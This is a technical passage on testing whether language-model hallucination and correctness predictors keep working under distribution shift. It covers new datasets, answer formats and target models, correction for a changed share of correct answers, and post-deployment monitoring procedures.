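A predictor that has learned which topics and tasks go with errors keeps its score only while new data resemble the training data. Even a genuine sign of error may not carry over, because a token probability of 0.6 can be a warning from one target model and quite normal for another. Such a difference between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift. To find out how much shift a predictor tolerates, a builder can run a sequence of tests that move further and further from the training data:

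| Test | Held-out material | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | Questions from the same source, split by question | The predictor works on more questions of the same kind |
| New topics | Whole subject areas | It works on subjects without labelled answers |
| New dataset | Questions that other people collected in another way | It does not depend on the habits of one dataset |
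| New answer format | For example, long answers if the training answers were short | It works on the kind of text a product will show |
| New target model | All answers from one model, to questions that are also new | Labels from one model can serve another |
| Later data | Answers from after a model update, or from a later month | It still works for this operator |

Each result needs two baselines, tested on the same held-out answers. Comparison with a predictor trained on the new kind of data shows how much performance the transfer lost. Comparison with an untrained score, such as average token probability, shows whether training on the old labels helped. Changing only the topic, task or model at one time also helps. Many published tests change several at once, which explains some of their apparent contradictions.

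### From one dataset to another

New topics alone can make a predictor perform much worse, as Seo and colleagues found on ParaRel. A new dataset can bring its performance close to chance. Dubanowska and colleagues used RAGTruth to train four kinds of classifier on Llama-2 7B's internal activity, and tuned ReDeEP on the same data. All five had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth, but between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD.

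ReDeEP has only a few settings to tune, but they did not transfer well either. With Llama-3 8B, it scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset using settings chosen for Dolly, and 0.50 using settings chosen for RAGTruth. A logistic regression trained on one RAGTruth task also did poorly on the other two, scoring 0.45 to 0.56, but it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on.

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained on RAGTruth and had more success. On HaluEval, another collection of supported and unsupported answers, their four observer models scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so training on the same task did not guarantee good transfer.

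They may have got the better result because they compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting, which limited how much the probe could memorise. Without this step and with default settings, one probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly (0.9995), while test scores on RAGTruth fell to between 0.79 and 0.85. But the test dataset and the source of the hidden states also differed from those of Dubanowska and colleagues, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered.

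*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum et al., 2026) narrows down the causes a little by comparing two small neural networks that use information about the ten most likely tokens at each position of an answer. LOS-Net receives only the tokens' probabilities. GURI also receives a code for each token, so it can learn to treat a choice between two names differently from a choice between two phrasings. The target models were Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B.

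When the researchers trained on HotpotQA and tested on TriviaQA, or the reverse, GURI scored an average of 0.04 higher than LOS-Net. But when either the training or the test data came from a version of Natural Questions that supplies a passage with each question, both networks averaged 0.53.

The share of correct answers cannot explain this, because it was similar on TriviaQA (59 to 61%) and Natural Questions (55 to 63%) but much lower on HotpotQA (25 to 30%). The passage is a more likely cause, since a model that copies a wrong phrase from a passage may give every token a high probability. Goldshtein and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in other ways too.

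Some kinds of features still work on questions that come with a passage. Tong and colleagues fitted their word-removal predictor on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to DROP, a dataset of such questions. Its AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen. Perhaps the change in a model's preference when a program deletes words is related to correctness in much the same way with or without a passage. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) similarly reports that its feature-based predictor held up better on unfamiliar data than SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on hidden states.

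### From short answers to long ones

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, so it would be convenient to train a predictor on short answers and use it on both. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, using probes that score how likely each token is to be part of an invented name, date or citation. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the long answers using web search, and its labels matched a human marker's on 84% of 50 examples.

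On short TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained specifically for short answers. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained specifically for those, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. A developer whose product writes long answers therefore needs at least some labelled long answers for training.

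They also tested their probes on mathematical solutions, where both the format and what counted as an error were new. A linear probe scored 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.85 and 0.79, so the probe did better only on the larger model.

More labels do not make up for the wrong kind of labels. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples without passages, labelled by word overlap, and tested them on RAGTruth. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, while probes trained on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth responses scored 0.88 to 0.89. The two sets also differed in other settings, but removing the largest of those differences still left a gap of 0.08 to 0.21.

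### From one target model to another

Obeso and colleagues report strong transfer between models. They trained probes for five models and tested each probe on the other models' answers, where the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. However, the probe's own model read each finished answer, and the probe used the hidden states from that reading rather than those of the model that wrote the answer.

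Rathmayr and colleagues use the same arrangement with their observer models. Leaving one writer model's answers out of the training data lowered performance by at most about 0.02, even when none of the test prompts occurred in training. All six writers date from 2023, so newer models may be a harder test. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that Mistral could judge Llama's answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict other models' correctness from text, and found that this ability transferred better to new model families than to a new dataset.

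Transfer is much harder for a predictor that reads the target model's own hidden states, because the hundredth number in Qwen's hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth in Llama's. Sharma and colleagues tested their predictor LOTUS on this problem, keeping the dataset and the labelling rule the same. They fitted a linear map from the new model's features to the old model's, using pairs of unlabelled responses, and then applied the old classifier. The pooled AUROC values are:

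| Training model → target model | Dataset | Trained on the target model | Transferred with the map | Transferred without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Qwen2.5 7B | TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

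The within-question AUROC with the map was also only 0.02 to 0.04 below that of a predictor trained on the target model, so the transferred predictor did more than recognize hard questions. The method needs no new labels, but it needs access to both models' hidden states. The test covered two models of similar size and did not change the dataset.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, training on two families and testing on the third, using seven datasets. Four existing detectors based on internal activity averaged between 0.49 and 0.52 on each target model, much like LOTUS without its map. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, averaged 0.69 to 0.72. The paper's own method, also called CHORD, learns from how the parts of a hidden state relate to one another across layers and tokens. It averaged 0.79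 to 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen models.

In the paper's preliminary tests, the training and target models answered the same questions, which allows leakage. CHORD's main result is fully convincing only if its test questions were also new.

Labels can also differ between studies. Deng and colleagues label a refusal as truthful, whereas Goldshtein and colleagues label it as an error unless it contains the reference answer. A predictor trained on one study's data and tested on the other's would therefore tend to misclassify refusals.

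Token probabilities have the same meaning in every model, but their typical values differ. Goldshtein and colleagues trained predictors on one model and tested them on another, using all six ordered pairs of their three models on each of the three datasets. LOS-Net beat the target model's plain confidence in only 7 of the 18 cases, while GURI did so in 17. In five cases, GURI also beat a LOS-Net trained on the target model. When both the model and the dataset changed, however, the transferred networks no longer beat plain confidence on average.

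Features that need only text are easy to compute for any model, and *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of detectors, names this portability as the main advantage of such features. But a feature's weight learned on one model may not suit another, and there is little direct evidence on this. *BEACON* (2026) compared the average values of 31 features on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Seven, mostly ones that require access to the model's internals, differed by a factor of more than three. The paper leaves testing its 15 text-only features on other models to future work. It proposes rescaling the features with 50 to 100 unlabelled answers from the new model, which seems worth trying but is also untested.

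Agreement features can mislead a predictor when it is applied to a new model. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) gives an example in which two models, LLaDA and Dream, answered the same question about Dickens three times each, and all six answers were wrong. LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream gave three different answers. A predictor that learned from Dream's answers to associate disagreement with errors would rate LLaDA's answer as likely to be correct.

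### When the share of correct answers changes

A predictor's probabilities depend on how common correct answers were in its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) found that detectors that mark unsupported words in a text still reflect the error rate of their training data when tested on data with a different rate. One detector was trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the answers contained something unsupported, and it marked too many words wherever errors were rare. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where few words are unsupported, marked too few in other summaries.

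PsiloQA's F1 score was 0.55 on a set of summaries in which 47% of the words were unsupported, and 0.07 on RAGTruth answers in which 4% were. F1 scores from such different datasets are hard to compare, because flagging every word would produce a similar gap, with scores of at most 0.64 on the summaries and 0.08 on the answers. GPT-5-mini, which received only instructions and was allowed to reason, scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six tasks in the benchmark. The RAGTruth detector's scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.87.

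If only the share of correct answers has changed, a short calculation corrects the probabilities. It uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a correct answer in the new data) / (odds of a correct answer in the training data)

Suppose a predictor trained on data with 50% correct answers gives a new answer a 0.80 probability of being correct, and 80% of answers in the new data are correct. The predicted odds for this answer are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The overall odds of a correct answer are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 in the training data and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in the new data. The corrected odds are therefore 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, and the corrected probability is 16 / 17 ≈ 0.94. If only 20% of the new answers were correct, the corrected probability would be 0.50.

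In a logistic regression, the correction for 80% adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the constant b for every answer, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. (If the builder gave both classes equal total weight during fitting, an option in many programs, the training share in the formula is 50% whatever the data contained.)

The calculation assumes that correct answers have the same features as before, and that wrong ones do too. This fails if a new model makes its mistakes more consistently. Suppose 80% of the old model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones had high agreement, so that half-and-half data gave the probability of 0.80 above. The new model is right 80% of the time, but 60% of its wrong answers have high agreement. An answer with high agreement is then correct with probability

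0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.84

An operator who relied on the corrected value of 0.94 would expect 6% of these answers to be wrong, when in fact 16% are.

The assumption also fails if the target model is the same but users ask easier questions. If 87.5% of the new questions in the running example are easy, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 80%, but the model still answers 90% of easy questions correctly. The easy-or-hard predictor's scores therefore need no correction, and applying one would wrongly raise its score for easy questions from 0.9 to 0.97.

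The builder can find out which case applies by labelling some new answers. The correction is appropriate if correct answers and wrong answers each have the same distribution of scores as in the original test. If instead the share of correct answers at each score is unchanged, the builder can keep the old probabilities. If neither holds, the builder needs to recalibrate or retrain.

Even where the correction is appropriate, the share of new answers that are correct is only an estimate. If 160 of 200 new answers are correct, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 74% to 86%, and a prediction of 0.80 could be corrected to anything from 0.92 to 0.96.

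### Checking the predictor after deployment

The most relevant test data are the operator's own, and they keep changing. The following procedure covers both the launch and later updates:

1. Record everything that can affect the features, including the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the numerical precision. Rathmayr and colleagues once ran an observer model at a different precision by accident, and the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. A change of hosting can therefore break a hidden-state predictor even if the model is the same.

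2. Label a random sample of a few hundred recent answers to different questions, using the original labelling rules. The sample should include answers that the operator withheld as well as those that users saw.

3. Compute the AUROC, the calibration error and the accuracy above the threshold, and compare them with the original test, using a bootstrap over questions. If the ranking is as good as before but the probabilities are off, recalibrate the scores. If the ranking is worse, retrain with the new labels included. In either case, set part of the new sample aside to test the revised predictor, and check that it beats the best untrained score.

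4. Keep labelling a random selection of high-scored answers. If people review only the answers that the predictor flags, they never see its confident errors.

5. After a model update, put a stored set of test questions to both the old and the new version. Answers that still mean the same can keep their labels, so only the changed ones need marking. Because the questions are the same, any change in accuracy beyond sampling noise comes from the model and not from its users.

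The fourth step may take several weeks to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose 10% of the answers an operator shows are wrong, and someone labels 200 of the shown answers each week. The expected number of errors in each weekly sample is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the error rate rises to 15%, the expected number becomes 30, which could still be chance in a single week. Over four weeks, the expected total rises from 80 to 120, which is unlikely to be chance because the standard deviation is about 8.5.

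If the operator labels high-scored and low-scored answers at different rates, each group must be weighted by its share of all answers. Suppose 85% of 200 shown answers and 23% of 200 withheld ones are correct. The simple average is 54%, but shown answers make up 70% of all answers, so the estimated overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 66%. For the same reason, the operator should add the confident errors to the retraining data together with the correct answers from the same sample. Adding only the errors would teach the predictor that high agreement signals a mistake.

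Between rounds of labelling, a program can track the feature averages and the share of answers above the threshold. A higher share does not necessarily mean that more answers are correct. On Ding's science questions, an operator who switched from gpt-4.1-mini to gpt-4.1 would have seen agreement rise, but would have needed new labels to find out that accuracy had not risen.
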